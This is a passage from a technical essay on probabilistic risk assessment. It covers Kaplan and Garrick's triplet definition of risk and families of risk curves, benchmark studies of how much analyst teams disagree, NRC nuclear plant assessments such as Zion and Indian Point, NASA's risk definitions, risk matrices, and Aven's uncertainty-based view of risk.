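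Φᵢ = φᵢ + Φᵢ₊₁

The analyst is uncertain about both terms on the right, and has to add curves rather than numbers. The operation for this is a convolution. With Πᵢ for the probability curve of Φᵢ, and assuming that the two uncertainties are independent:

Πᵢ(Φ) = ∫ Πᵢ₊₁(Φ − φ) pᵢ(φ) dφ

A total of 10, for example, could be 3 from scenario i and 7 from the worse scenarios, or 4 and 6, and so on. For each split, the analyst multiplies the two probabilities, then adds up the products across all splits.

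In the warehouse example with four scenarios, suppose the analyst's knowledge is equivalent to 10,000 years of records from similar warehouses, with 500 leaking roofs, 100 burst pipes, 20 fires in one room and one fire that destroyed the building. Each frequency then has a gamma curve whose shape is the number of events and whose rate is 10,000 years. Gamma curves with the same rate can be convolved by adding their shapes. The shape is 1 for the worst fire, 21 for either kind of fire, 121 with burst pipes included, and 621 for all four scenarios. The means of these curves equal the probabilities calculated earlier.

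| Damage of at least (thousands of dollars) | 10th percentile (per year) | Mean (per year) | 90th percentile (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0589 | 0.0621 | 0.0653 |
| 10 | 0.0107 | 0.0121 | 0.0135 |
| 100 | 0.0015 | 0.0021 | 0.0027 |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.00023 |

Plotting each column against the damage gives three members of the family. The 90th-percentile curve has a height of 0.0027 at 100,000 dollars, which means that the analyst is 90% confident that losses of 100,000 dollars or more happen no more than 0.0027 times a year. The curves almost touch on the left but are far apart on the right, where the 90th percentile is about 22 times the 10th, because the estimate for the worst fire depends on a single event. A single curve would not show this difference in uncertainty.

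The 90% applies to one level of damage at a time. The analyst may be less than 90% confident that the true curve lies below the 90th-percentile curve along its whole length, since the true curve could rise above it at any of the four levels.

Convolution in this simple form also assumes that learning one frequency would tell the analyst nothing about the others. Kaplan and Garrick give a second version for the common cases where it would. Suppose a safety system fails only if two valves of the same make both fail, and an analyst thinks the chance of failure for this make is either 0.001 or 0.019, with equal probability. Both valves share whichever value is correct, so the chance that both fail is either 0.000001 or 0.000361, which averages 0.000181. Squaring the mean chance of 0.01 gives only 0.0001, a little over half as much. Neither valve causes the other to fail and no common cause makes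 them fail together, so the error comes entirely from replacing the curve with its mean before multiplying.

Kaplan and Garrick show how to reduce the family of curves to one number by calculating the expected utility of each curve and averaging the results, weighted by each curve's probability. Because expected utility is a sum of likelihoods multiplied by values, this average equals the expected utility of the mean curve. Someone who makes a single choice by expected utility therefore needs only the mean curve. The rest of the family is useful to someone who can still wait and gather evidence, because its width shows how far the estimate might move.

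Kaplan and Garrick also thought the family of curves would make the term "relative risk" unnecessary. Engineers used this term when they trusted a comparison between two designs more than the risk calculated for either. Kaplan and Garrick found it awkward and suggested putting the two designs' families of curves side by side. But a comparison can be more certain than either risk, and the curves may not show this. Suppose design A has two of some troublesome part where design B has one, and so fails twice as often. If the part fails either 0.001 or 0.01 times a year, A fails 0.002 or 0.02 times a year and B fails 0.001 or 0.01 times. The ranges overlap, so someone looking at the two families could easily conclude that the choice is unclear, although B is better whichever figure is right.

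### Whether two rational analysts must agree

Kaplan and Garrick claim that any two rational observers with the same information must calculate the same family of curves. They take this view from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that a probability is subjective because it describes someone's knowledge, but objective because it does not depend on that person's personality. Kaplan later called this "evidence-based" probability.

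Two analysts who use Bayes' theorem can still disagree, because the theorem does not specify a starting curve. A second analyst of the turbine might begin with a gamma curve whose shape is 0.5 and whose rate is 1 year. This analyst also expects 0.5 trips a year, but gives that expectation much less weight than the first does. After 3 trips in 2 years, the second analyst's mean is 3.5/3 = 1.17 trips a year, compared with 0.83 for the first. After 30 trips in 20 years, the two means are 1.45 and 1.33. More evidence brings the analysts closer together, but there is very little evidence about rare accidents.

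Jaynes could reply that the two analysts must have had different background knowledge, since they would otherwise have started from the same curve. That may be so, but it makes the claim very hard to test, because one can always explain a disagreement between real analysts by saying that their knowledge differed or that one of them was irrational. An experiment can still show how closely competent analysts agree when they receive the same documents about the same plant.

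The European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, organized several such experiments in the 1980s. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) lists four, covering system reliability, common-cause failures, human reliability, and the modeling of event sequences. They used realistic problems and were meant partly to measure the uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessment. *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988) reports that fifteen teams from eleven countries took part in the human reliability exercise.

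A family of curves may show too little uncertainty. In an early exercise on the reliability of systems, each team gave an error range with its estimate, and these ranges were significantly narrower than the spread between the teams. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) cite this finding in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, their report on the ASSURANCE project, a later and larger experiment that ran from 1998 to 2001.

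Seven teams in that project analyzed the same ammonia store, which supplied a fertilizer factory. It had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurized tanks, a pipeline, a ship terminal and a loading bay for trucks. The teams received the same documents, visited the site once, and shared the answers to their questions. Six teams estimated frequencies, while the seventh counted how many independent failures it would take to cause each accident.

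The six teams' frequency estimates for the same accident differed by a factor of up to about 25,000. The organizers found that some of the reasons were trivial. For one leak, the teams had considered anything from 10 to 1,000 meters of the same pipe. For another pipe, one team assumed 8,000 hours of use a year and another assumed 20. The organizers set common values for the pipe lengths, hours of use and numbers of deliveries, and the teams recalculated.

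| Accident | Highest estimate divided by lowest, at first | After common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| Eight-inch feeding pipe leaks | 42 | 26 |
| Ship separates from unloading arm | 1,400 | 600 |
| Truck separates from unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that the remaining differences were mostly within a factor of 10 to 100, except for the truck's unloading arm. But in their own figures, the estimates for the ship's unloading arm still differed by a factor of about 600, and those for the truck's tank had moved further apart because one team's figure rose more than 600-fold. Much of the spread for the truck's unloading arm came from one team, which divided the accident into four possible causes but had data for only one. It guessed the rest, and those guesses dominated its result.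 Without that team, the highest estimate would be 40 times the lowest.

The teams also disagreed about consequences. In one analysis, gas from a ship's burst tank would be concentrated enough to kill some people up to 65 meters away, and in two others up to 10 kilometers away. The figures the teams had found in the literature for how much ammonia would evaporate from the water ranged from 8% to 60%. The teams also defined "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank differently. Some assumed that the whole contents would escape at once, and others that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid. On the final risk curves, which used an invented population, the number of deaths at a frequency of one in 100,000 years ranged from 20 to 2,000.

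These results are consistent with Kaplan and Garrick's claim in one sense, because the teams did not use the same evidence and models. They chose different databases and sometimes took different numbers from the same database. Lauridsen and colleagues call this "operational" uncertainty, meaning differences that come from the analysts' judgments, habits and working constraints. The teams still agreed fairly well about which accidents were more likely than others.

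*International case study comparing PSA modeling approaches for nuclear digital I&C* (Porthin, Shin and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to a fair test. Six teams modeled the digital protection system of an invented reactor, using the same description and the same invented failure data. Their first results differed enormously because the teams had made different groupings of the components that might fail together. After they agreed on one grouping, their final estimates of core damage frequency ranged from 6.28 to 7.78 per 100,000 reactor-years, a difference of 24%.

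That agreement somewhat overstates how similar the teams' models were. The teams also ran a version in which the two halves of the protection system could not fail together, and every team got between 5.08 and 5.10. At least 65% of each total therefore came from failures that the teams had little reason to dispute. The part that depended on how they modeled the protection system ranged from about 1.2 to 2.7, a factor of more than two. Some of this spread arose because five teams applied the given probability of software failure to each module, while the sixth divided it among the modules. Two teams also used a shortcut in their software that made one type of component look about ten times as risky as it did in the other models.

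Analysts who share data, definitions and models get similar answers, as Kaplan and Garrick would expect. But the six teams settled on theirs by negotiating, and evidence alone did not tell them how to group the components. A company that commissions a risk assessment usually gets one team's choices. If the team's curves include only its uncertainty about failure data, a "90% confident" curve warrants less than 90% confidence.

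Agreement also doesn't show that the teams are right. *Lessons learned on benchmarking from the international human reliability analysis empirical study* (Boring, Forester and colleagues) describes a human-error study that compared analysts' predictions with what nuclear crews did in a control-room simulator. Nobody can run a comparable test on the rupture of a 15,000-tonne tank.

### Frequencies that nobody can observe

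All of these curves express uncertainty about a frequency, but for a unique system it is unclear what that frequency is. Kaplan and Garrick define the frequency of turbine trips as the average over a thought experiment in which the plant runs for "millions, and millions of years". No plant lasts that long, so the experiment has to restart many times with the same plant, and someone has to decide what "the same" means. If every repetition has the same worn bearing and the same tired operator on the same night, the accident may happen every time or never. If the bearings and operators vary, the frequency depends on how much they vary. The frequency therefore depends on the choices of whoever sets up the thought experiment, although Kaplan and Garrick call a frequency a well-defined, objective number.

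George Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer whom Kaplan and Garrick thank for many discussions, argued in *The Concept of Probability in Safety Assessments of Technological Systems* (1990) that the subjectivist theory, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief, is the right framework for safety assessment because it lets analysts combine expert opinion with operating records. He separated the models that describe a system from the analyst's uncertainty about the models' parameters and assumptions. On this view, a failure rate is a model parameter, and an analyst can be uncertain about it without believing that a million-year experiment exists somewhere.

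The mathematician Bruno de Finetti had shown why someone who thinks only in degrees of belief may still use such parameters. His argument starts from exchangeability. A series of events is exchangeable for you if their order makes no difference to your probabilities. With a coin, for example, you might consider heads-heads-tails exactly as probable as tails-heads-heads. De Finetti proved that if you take this attitude toward a series that could continue without end, your probabilities must have the following form for any particular sequence of n tosses with k heads:

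P(sequence) = ∫ φᵏ(1 − φ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ p(φ) dφ

In other words, you must reason as if the coin had some unknown frequency of heads φ and you had a probability curve over it. That curve follows from your beliefs about observable tosses alone. Setting n and k to 1 gives Kaplan and Garrick's formula for the next toss.

This replaces a puzzle about imaginary experiments with a question that engineers can discuss, which is whether the events are alike enough that their order doesn't matter. For valves of one make in similar service, they often are. This is more doubtful for the years of a plant's life, because equipment ages, operators learn, and a serious accident changes how people run the plant afterward. A record in which the trips all came early then means something different from one in which they all came late. Aven, who defines risk in terms of uncertainty and treats probability as one way to express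 it, reserves frequencies for cases such as a drawing pin that someone can throw repeatedly.

Probabilistic risk assessment avoids much of the difficulty by working with ordinary parts. An analyst can estimate how often a standard pump fails to start without imagining a million copies of the reactor. The method helps less with a step that has no series of comparable cases, such as whether a particular crew will misread a particular set of instruments during an accident that has never happened. An analyst can still draw a probability curve for that step, but it will be based almost entirely on judgment.

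## How the three questions organize nuclear and aerospace assessments

Analysts can draw probability curves only for scenarios they have thought of. Kaplan called finding scenarios "part science and a large part art", but explained how the definition narrows the search.

Kaplan pictures the as-planned scenario, S₀, as a path through the system's possible states. When a reactor starts up, for example, operators withdraw the control rods, the water heats up, steam reaches the turbine, and the generator feeds the grid. An accident is a path that leaves the planned one at an initiating event and continues to an end state. The analyst can go through the plan step by step and ask what could prevent each step.

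Event trees trace scenarios forward from an initiating event, and fault trees trace them back from an end state. Kaplan adds that an analyst can start in the middle, with a condition such as "the plant has no electricity", and ask what could cause it and what it could lead to. All of these methods treat an accident as a chain of events, a view some safety engineers dispute.

Kaplan also recommended a trick from TRIZ, a Russian theory of inventive problem solving. The analyst asks how to make something go wrong on purpose, instead of asking what can go wrong. For a backup generator, the usual question may bring to mind worn bearings and a flat battery. An analyst trying to make it fail may think of getting water into the fuel or flooding the basement where the generator stands, both of which can also happen by accident.

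### From a power failure to people downwind

A reactor that has shut down still needs cooling, because its fuel keeps giving off heat. The pumps usually run on electricity from the grid. If the grid fails, emergency diesel generators should start. If they fail too, the plant is in a station blackout, and the operators have a few hours to restore power before the core overheats.

Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a guide they wrote for the NRC, use a frequency of 0.05 per year as an example for the loss of outside power. They point out that this does not mean one loss every 20 years on schedule, only that the gaps between losses average 20 years. Suppose that the generators then fail with a probability of 0.001, and that nobody restores power in time with a probability of 0.1 (both figures are invented). The frequency of core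 damage by this route is:

0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000005 per year

This is five in a million per year, or once in 200,000 years on average. Each factor after the first is a probability given everything that came before it. The 0.1, for example, is the chance of a late repair when the grid is down and the generators have already failed. A hurricane that knocks down power lines may also block the roads that repair crews need, so a late repair may be much more likely after a hurricane than after a substation fault. An analyst who knows this should treat the hurricane and the substation fault as separate initiating events.

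The scenario now includes a sequence of events and its frequency, but not yet any harm to people. The NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project* page divides a full assessment into three levels. The calculation so far belongs to Level 1, which follows accidents as far as core damage. Level 2 follows the melted core and the containment, and estimates how often radioactivity escapes, how much, and when. Level 3 adds the weather, population, evacuation and land use, and estimates deaths, illnesses and costs. The National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014) calls these the plant, containment and site models.

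Suppose that the containment fails badly in one blackout meltdown out of five, and that the wind blows toward the nearest town one day in five. The single Level 1 scenario then becomes three rows in the final table:

| Scenario | Frequency per million years | Early deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Blackout, core melts, containment holds in nearly all the radioactivity | 4 | 0 |
| Blackout, core melts, large release, wind away from the town | 0.8 | 2 |
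| Blackout, core melts, large release, wind toward the town | 0.2 | 50 |

All three levels help answer the questions about scenarios and likelihoods, because each level makes the scenarios longer and divides their frequencies among more outcomes. Only Level 3 answers the question about consequences, if these are defined as harm to people.

Many assessments stop before that point. According to the National Research Council, every American nuclear plant has a probabilistic risk assessment, although no rule requires one for existing plants, and most are Level 1 studies with some elements of Level 2. In these studies the consequence is core damage or a large early release. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the frequency of core damage as a substitute for the risk of later cancer, and the frequency of a large early release as a substitute for the risk of early death, because these frequencies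 are easier to calculate.

Before 2011, the Tokyo Electric Power Company assessed the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi and estimated the frequency of core damage at about one in a million per year. Its analysts included station blackouts among the scenarios, but they studied one reactor at a time and considered only causes inside the plant. Their estimate of a blackout's likelihood also depended on the assumption that a reactor without power could draw some from its neighbor. That assumption failed in March 2011, when the earthquake and tsunami struck several reactors together and no neighboring reactor could supply power to Units 1, 2 and 3.

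### Trees as matrices

A real assessment has thousands of paths through each level, so analysts need a way to connect the paths from one level to the next. Kaplan (1982), in *Matrix Theory Formalism for Event Tree Analysis*, observed that an event tree can be written as a matrix, a grid of numbers. Each row is a starting state, each column is an end state, and each entry is the probability of getting from one to the other. Analysts can join two trees by multiplying their matrices if the end states of the first are the starting states of the second.

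Take two initiating events at an invented plant, a loss of outside power (0.05 per year) and a small pipe break (0.001 per year). The plant can end up with a melted core in two conditions, with or without working sprays to cool the containment. A blackout stops the sprays, so the loss of outside power leads to a melt without sprays with a probability of 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001, and never to a melt with sprays. Suppose the pipe break leads to a melt with sprays with a probability of 0.02 and to one without sprays with a probability of 0.001. The frequencies of the two conditions are:

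- melt with sprays: 0.05 × 0 + 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002 per year
- melt without sprays: 0.05 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000006 per year

The containment matrix gives the chance of a large release from each condition, say 0.01 with sprays and 0.2 without. Multiplying again gives 0.00002 × 0.01 + 0.000006 × 0.2 = 0.0000014 large releases per year. The whole calculation has the form:

f × M × C × S

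Here f is the row of initiating event frequencies, and M, C and S are the matrices for plant, containment and site. Tracing the total back through the matrices shows where it came from:

| Initiating event | Core damage, per million years | Large release, per million years |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of outside power | 5 | 1 |
| Small pipe break | 21 | 0.4 |
| Total | 26 | 1.4 |

The pipe break causes 80 percent of the core damage, but the loss of outside power causes about 70 percent of the large releases. A company protecting its investment in the reactor should therefore work on the pipes first, while a regulator protecting people nearby should start with the power supply.

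The multiplication is valid only if the intermediate condition includes everything that affects the later stages. An earthquake that melts the core may also crack the containment and destroy bridges needed for evacuation. An analyst who records only "melt without sprays" will assume the same containment performance and evacuation for the earthquake as for a pump failure. Defining more conditions avoids this error but creates more work for the people who analyze the containment.

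### Zion and Indian Point

The first large assessments to apply the 1981 framework covered two nuclear plants, Zion, on Lake Michigan north of Chicago, and Indian Point, on the Hudson north of New York. Both stood close to very large populations, so regulators paid particular attention to them after Three Mile Island. The plants' owners, Commonwealth Edison, Consolidated Edison and the Power Authority of the State of New York, started with a smaller report. The *Indian Point and Zion Near Site Study* (1980) included a "mini study" based on WASH-1400, some ideas for new safety features, and a schedule for a detailed reliability analysis. Garrick's firm then worked on the full studies.

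Siu and colleagues single out the Zion and Indian Point studies for their systematic treatment of uncertainty and of hazards such as fires and earthquakes. WASH-1400 had analyzed fire only cursorily, even though a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had shown how serious one could be. Both later studies modeled fires in detail. The Zion study considered seven hazards outside the normal working of the plant's systems: earthquakes, fires, floods, wind, aircraft crashes, explosions of hazardous cargo, and fragments from a broken turbine.

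The Zion team organized its results with matrices. Sancaktar (1982), in *An Illustration of Matrix Formulation for a Probabilistic Risk‐Assessment Study*, describes the method as a "superstructure" for the large amount of data from the trees, and notes that it also identifies the largest contributors to the risk. The team drew 14 event trees for failures inside the plant and sorted the resulting meltdowns into 21 plant damage states, according to the kind of accident, whether the core melted early or late, and whether the containment's fans and sprays were working. One state covered accidents in which coolant escaped through a connecting pipe and bypassed the containment. The containment specialists could work from these descriptions without knowing which pump or valve had failed.

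The two studies showed uncertainty as Kaplan and Garrick had proposed, with probability curves for the frequencies and families of risk curves for the results. This was new to most regulators. At a public meeting, the NRC's staff went through the Indian Point study with the commissioners to explain its techniques and the uncertainty in its results. In 1985 the commissioners drew on the owners' assessments when they allowed the Indian Point reactors to keep running.

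The NRC also paid for independent reviews. The reviewers of the Zion study divided the work as the original team had, with Brookhaven National Laboratory reviewing the containment and the consequences, and Sandia National Laboratories reviewing the plant. *Review and Evaluation of the Zion Probabilistic Safety Study*, by Berry, Brisbin and colleagues, presents Sandia's findings. Sandia's reviewers considered the study comprehensive and competent, but found that it omitted a path that turned out to matter more than any it included.

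The path begins with the loss of component cooling water, which cools equipment around the plant. The seals on the main coolant pumps then overheat, and after about 30 minutes coolant leaks through them at 1,200 gallons a minute. Safety injection pumps should replace the lost coolant, but they need component cooling water too, so they fail and the core melts. The Zion team had considered the loss of component cooling water as an initiating event, but had used an event tree for an ordinary reactor shutdown, which had no branch for leaking pump seals. When Berry and colleagues added the path, it had the highest frequency of any on their revised list.

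Someone working backward from the end state might have caught this, because a fault tree for "coolant lost and not replaced" would have shown the same cooling system under both branches. The format also let the reviewers add the missing path, recalculate the damage states it affected, and leave the rest of the study alone. They also corrected the Zion team's assumption that the main system for feeding water to the steam generators would never be available after a shutdown, which they thought too pessimistic.

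In a later assessment of Zion for the NRC, analysts again found that accidents caused by pump seal failure were relatively frequent. They also compared Zion with Surry, a plant in Virginia, and attributed Zion's higher risk to more frequent core damage and more people living nearby. The owners could reduce the frequency of core damage by changing the plant, but they can't do much about how many people live near it.

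### The NRC's definition and its fourth question

The NRC's glossary defines risk as "the combined answer to three questions", the same three Kaplan and Garrick asked. Siu and colleagues credit the definition to the 1981 paper and write that the NRC has used it ever since. They value it because it preserves the descriptions of accidents and distinguishes frequent small accidents from rare large ones. They admit that many practitioners, and some NRC documents, still describe risk as probability times consequence.

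On its *Level 3 PRA Project* page, the NRC introduces the product of likelihood and consequences as the "traditional definition" of risk, then presents the three questions as the way an assessment is done. It adds a fourth question that modern assessments also address: how confident are we in the answers to the other three?

The probability curves in the 1981 definition already cover part of this fourth question. But the NRC also asks about confidence in the answer to "what can go wrong?", and curves for the listed scenarios don't show how good the list is. For example, the Zion team could have drawn every curve correctly and still have missed the pump seals.

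The NRC still uses the product of likelihood and consequence because it has to compare risks with limits. In its safety goals of 1986, it decided that nuclear accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of early death that an average person near a plant faces from other accidents. It set a matching objective for cancer. In the blackout example, the three rows average 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 50 = 11.6 early deaths per million years. If 10,000 people live nearby, each faces a risk of about 1.2 in a billion per year from this accident. When the NRC set its goals, an American's chance of dying in an accident was roughly 1 in 2,000 per year, and 0.1 percent of that is 500 in a billion. The plant could have hundreds of such scenarios and still meet the goal for early deaths.

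This test requires one number per person, which can be calculated from the triplets as a product of likelihood and consequence. The number does not show that one of the three scenarios would kill 50 people in a single town, which a regulator may also have good reason to care about. The NRC calls its approach "risk-informed", meaning that its staff consider the numbers along with safety margins, existing rules, and whether several independent layers of protection remain.

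The NRC's staff also had to summarize the uncertainty in a form they could compare with a limit. They considered testing both the mean and the 90th percentile of the core damage frequency, and settled on the mean. Siu and colleagues give an example in which the analyst is 90% confident that the frequency lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 per year. They use a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), so the median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is 2.7 in 100,000, higher than 76% of the distribution.

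The mean is higher because a small chance of a very high frequency pulls it up, so a less certain analyst reports a higher number. If the interval in the example ran from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000, with the same median, the mean would rise to about 50 in 100,000, nearly 19 times its original value. A plant could fail the test because its analysts know too little about it, which gives its owner a reason to find out more. But someone who sees only the mean cannot tell whether a plant is probably dangerous or just poorly understood.

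### One spacecraft, flown once

Fault trees came out of American missile and aerospace programs in the early 1960s, but NASA did not lead the field. According to its *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide for NASA Managers and Practitioners*, early estimates of the chance of getting astronauts to the moon and back were disappointingly low. NASA also distrusted the estimates, and it largely gave up such calculations for about two decades. It relied instead on methods such as failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers ask how each part could fail and what would happen if it did.

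According to Garrick (2001), in *The Starr/Garrick Special Symposium on Quantitative Risk Assessment*, the method began its slow return with the safety reforms that followed the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. NASA published its guide to the method in 2002 and a second edition in 2011. Its analysts have since used the method to estimate, in hindsight, how risky the first shuttle flights were.

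One reason to prefer scenarios to a part-by-part review is that problems often come from combinations of events, which an engineer who examines each event separately will miss. In a summary of the 2002 edition, NASA notes that several likely and nearly harmless events can combine into a severe accident.

NASA's analysts use the same three questions as the NRC, but they count more things as consequences. Boyer (2018), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, a presentation from the Johnson Space Center, lists loss of crew and loss of mission alongside core damage. NASA's general requirements for risk management define risk more broadly, as the potential to fall short of stated performance requirements, which can concern safety, technical performance, cost or schedule. They express risk as a set of triplets: the scenarios that lead to degraded performance, their likelihoods, and the severity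 of the degradation. Analysts may describe likelihood and severity in numbers or words, and should include the uncertainty in both. NASA also used this definition in its 2011 risk management handbook, which has since been replaced by a second version (NASA, 2024).

Under this definition, a telescope reaching orbit a year late counts as a consequence even if nobody was in danger. Project managers often have to choose between a safer valve and an earlier launch, and the definition lets them compare the two in one table. It also makes risk depend on the project's requirements. If a probe must return 1,000 images and will probably return 800, its managers can reduce the risk by building a better antenna or by lowering the requirement to 700. They cannot reduce the risk of death by relaxing a requirement, because deaths count as harm whatever the requirements are.

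The likelihood term changes as well. The NRC can speak of events per reactor-year because dozens of reactors run for decades, but a probe to Mars flies once and calls for a probability. Frequencies still come in through the parts. If a component fails at a constant rate of λ per day, the probability that it fails at least once during a mission of T days is:

P = 1 − e^(−λT)

At a constant rate of one failure per 10,000 days, the probability of at least one failure during a 200-day cruise is 1 − e^(−0.02), or about 0.02. The mission is unique, but the spacecraft uses types of valves, pumps and batteries that have flown on many other missions.

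The average of the analyst's curve is enough for a single mission, as it is for a single toss of the trick coin, but not for a series of missions. Suppose an engineer gives a probability of 0.1 that a rocket has a design flaw that will destroy it on every flight, and believes that it is otherwise perfect. A second rocket has no such flaw but has an independent 10% chance of failing on each flight. The two rockets are equally likely to fail on their first flight, but the first has a 90% chance of completing ten flights, and the second has only 0.9¹⁰, about 35%. NASA cannot treat each flight separately, because it sets limits on the risk to crews on repeated trips to the International Space Station. *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes a threshold, the highest risk to the crew that NASA will tolerate,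 from a goal, the lower risk that it wants developers to reach in the long run.

A leak on an uncrewed probe illustrates such an analysis (the figures are invented). In the as-planned scenario, the probe cruises to Mars, brakes into orbit, and photographs the surface for two years. It carries its hydrazine fuel in two tanks, either of which is enough for the mission. The initiating event is a leak from the pipe below one tank, with a probability of 0.01 during the mission. The analyst then considers three further events, which NASA's engineers call pivotal events. The probe may fail to detect the leak and close a valve in time, with a probability of 0.1. If it fails, the escaping hydrazine, which is corrosive, has a 0.2 probability of ruining the flight computer. If the computer survives, the hydrazine has a 0.5 probability of ruining the camera.

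| Scenario | Probability | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Leak, valve closes | 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 | One tank lost, mission completed |
| Leak continues, computer ruined | 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002 | Spacecraft lost |
| Leak continues, computer survives, camera ruined | 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.0004 | Photographs lost |
| Leak continues, nothing ruined | 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.0004 | One tank lost, mission completed |

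The first row matters even though the mission succeeds, because the probe now depends on its other tank. A stuck valve there, harmless on its own, would leave the probe without fuel. If the valve sticks with a probability of 0.005 and the two faults are independent, the probability of both is 0.009 × 0.005 = 0.000045. However, the faults may not be independent. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training* illustrates common-cause failure with a pair of valves of similar design on redundant lines. A bad batch of metal or an unexpected chill could affect both valves.

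The table also helps the designers decide what to improve. Moving the flight computer away from the pipe would prevent the loss of the spacecraft in this table but not the loss of the camera. A more reliable leak detector would make both losses less likely. The better choice depends on the weight and cost of each change, and on how much the photographs are worth compared with the spacecraft's other work.

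### Ranking and comparing

Because every scenario has the same three entries, analysts can compare a broken pipe with an oil fire or a hurricane, even though different specialists studied them. Engineers have found surprises this way since 1975, when small leaks turned out to matter more than large ones. Later assessments showed that station blackouts were important at many plants, and in 1988 the NRC required plants to be able to cool the core through a blackout of a specified length. In the worked example, that rule affects the last factor, the chance of a late repair. If longer-lasting batteries gave the operators enough extra time to reduce that chance from 0.1 to 0.02, the frequency of core damage from blackouts would fall from five in a million per year to one in a million.

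The same comparisons can show that a safeguard is useless. Siu and colleagues report that the NRC relaxed its requirements for controlling flammable gas in some types of containment after assessments showed that the equipment would not help in the accidents that mattered most. This change would have been hard to defend without a list of scenarios.

The rankings are fair only if analysts model every scenario with equal realism. To save time, they often start with deliberately pessimistic figures and refine them only where a scenario looks important. This is sensible for finding the largest contributors to risk. But if someone later uses the model for another purpose, a scenario that still has a pessimistic figure may look worse than one the team studied carefully. Siu and colleagues want the assessment to be realistic, with any extra caution added openly during decision-making.

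Practitioners have long disagreed about whether the numbers matter. Some consider the absolute numbers meaningless and say the useful results are the insights, such as the discovery that two safety systems share one supply of cooling water. Garrick recalls that early supporters emphasized insights because they were easier to sell. By 2001, he reports, practitioners felt strongly that the numbers mattered as much, because they lead people to act, as long as they are reported with their uncertainty. The case of the pump seals at Zion supports both views. Finding the shared cooling system was an insight, and recalculating the frequency showed the owners that this problem should come before the others on the list.

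Managers rarely read thousands of triplets, so analysts at NASA and elsewhere often condense them into a risk matrix. This is a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other, and it is unrelated to the matrices used to join event trees. Analysts place each scenario in a green, yellow or red square. The grid takes seconds to read and shows likelihood and consequence separately, which their product does not.

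Each band in a risk matrix covers a wide range. Suppose the middle band for likelihood runs from 0.001 to 0.01 per mission, and the middle band for cost runs from 10 to 100 million dollars. A scenario with a probability of 0.009 and a loss of 90 million dollars has an expected loss of 810,000 dollars. Another, with a probability of 0.0011 and a loss of 11 million dollars, has an expected loss of about 12,000 dollars. Both go into the same square, although the first has about 67 times the expected loss of the second. The matrix also can't show uncertainty about a probability, so analysts who think it could be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.01 still have to choose one square.

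The colors also depend on how finely the analysts divide their scenarios. "A joint in the fuel line leaks", with a probability of 0.005, belongs in the middle band. If the line has ten joints and an engineer lists each as a separate scenario, each has a probability of about 0.0005 and drops into the band below, where the square may be green. The ten probabilities still add up to 0.005 in a table of triplets, so the risk curve stays the same, but a manager who receives only the grid may see ten green scenarios instead of one yellow one.

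## The view that risk is uncertainty and probability only one description of it

A table of triplets, a risk curve and a risk matrix all include the likelihood of each scenario. Terje Aven, a professor of risk analysis at the University of Stavanger in Norway, argues that likelihoods belong to the description of a risk and not to the risk itself. In *On how to conceptualise and describe risk*, he points out that drivers face a risk whether or not anyone has estimated their chance of a crash. On this view, a probability is a tool for describing the risk, and the description can be poor.

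### Events, consequences and uncertainty

Aven (2010), in *A conceptual framework for risk assessment and risk management*, writes risk as (A, C, U). A stands for the initiating events, such as a gas leak. C stands for their consequences for something people value, such as lives, money or the environment. U is the uncertainty about whether A will happen and what C will be. The letters list the components of risk and are not meant to be multiplied.

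The definition includes consequences because uncertainty can be low even when the harm is great. The number of people who die on a country's roads changes little from year to year, so there is little uncertainty about next year's total. Aven notes that if risk were only uncertainty, we would have to call this risk small even though thousands of people will die.

Stating how large a risk is requires a description of it, which Aven writes as (A, C, U, P, K). A is the events, C their consequences and U the uncertainty about both. P is a probability in Kaplan and Garrick's sense, a degree of belief that the analyst measures against a random draw. K is the background knowledge behind that probability, made up of data, expert judgments, models and assumptions. Every probability is therefore conditional on K, written P(A | K). U stays in the description because K may be wrong, and P does not show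 how likely that is.

The same symbols define vulnerability and resilience. Vulnerability is (C, U | A), the consequences and uncertainty once an initiating event A has happened. For example, a person already in poor health is vulnerable to a certain virus. Resilience is the same thing for any event, including types nobody has seen before, so a resilient person would probably survive a new virus too.

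### What a probability can hide

Aven imagines a risk analyst in the 1970s who assigns a 1% probability to a diver on offshore oil projects developing health problems over the next 30 years. Nobody had strong evidence then that the work was harmful, but nobody understood its long-term effects well. Many of the divers later developed severe health problems.

The outcome does not prove that 1% was an unreasonable judgment in the 1970s. Aven objects that the number looks the same whether it comes from decades of medical records or from an absence of bad news, so a diver who heard only "1%" could not tell which it was.

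His other case concerns an oil installation with deteriorating equipment. The operations managers are worried, but the maintenance specialists are not, because they plan a special program to deal with the problem. The specialists put the probability of a leak at 10%, based on past data and the assumption that the program will work. The managers' worry does not change this figure. As an oil field ages, though, the wells produce more water, hydrogen sulfide and carbon dioxide, bacteria grow, and the operators add chemicals to cope. All of this can corrode the metal or make it brittle in ways that the past data do not cover.

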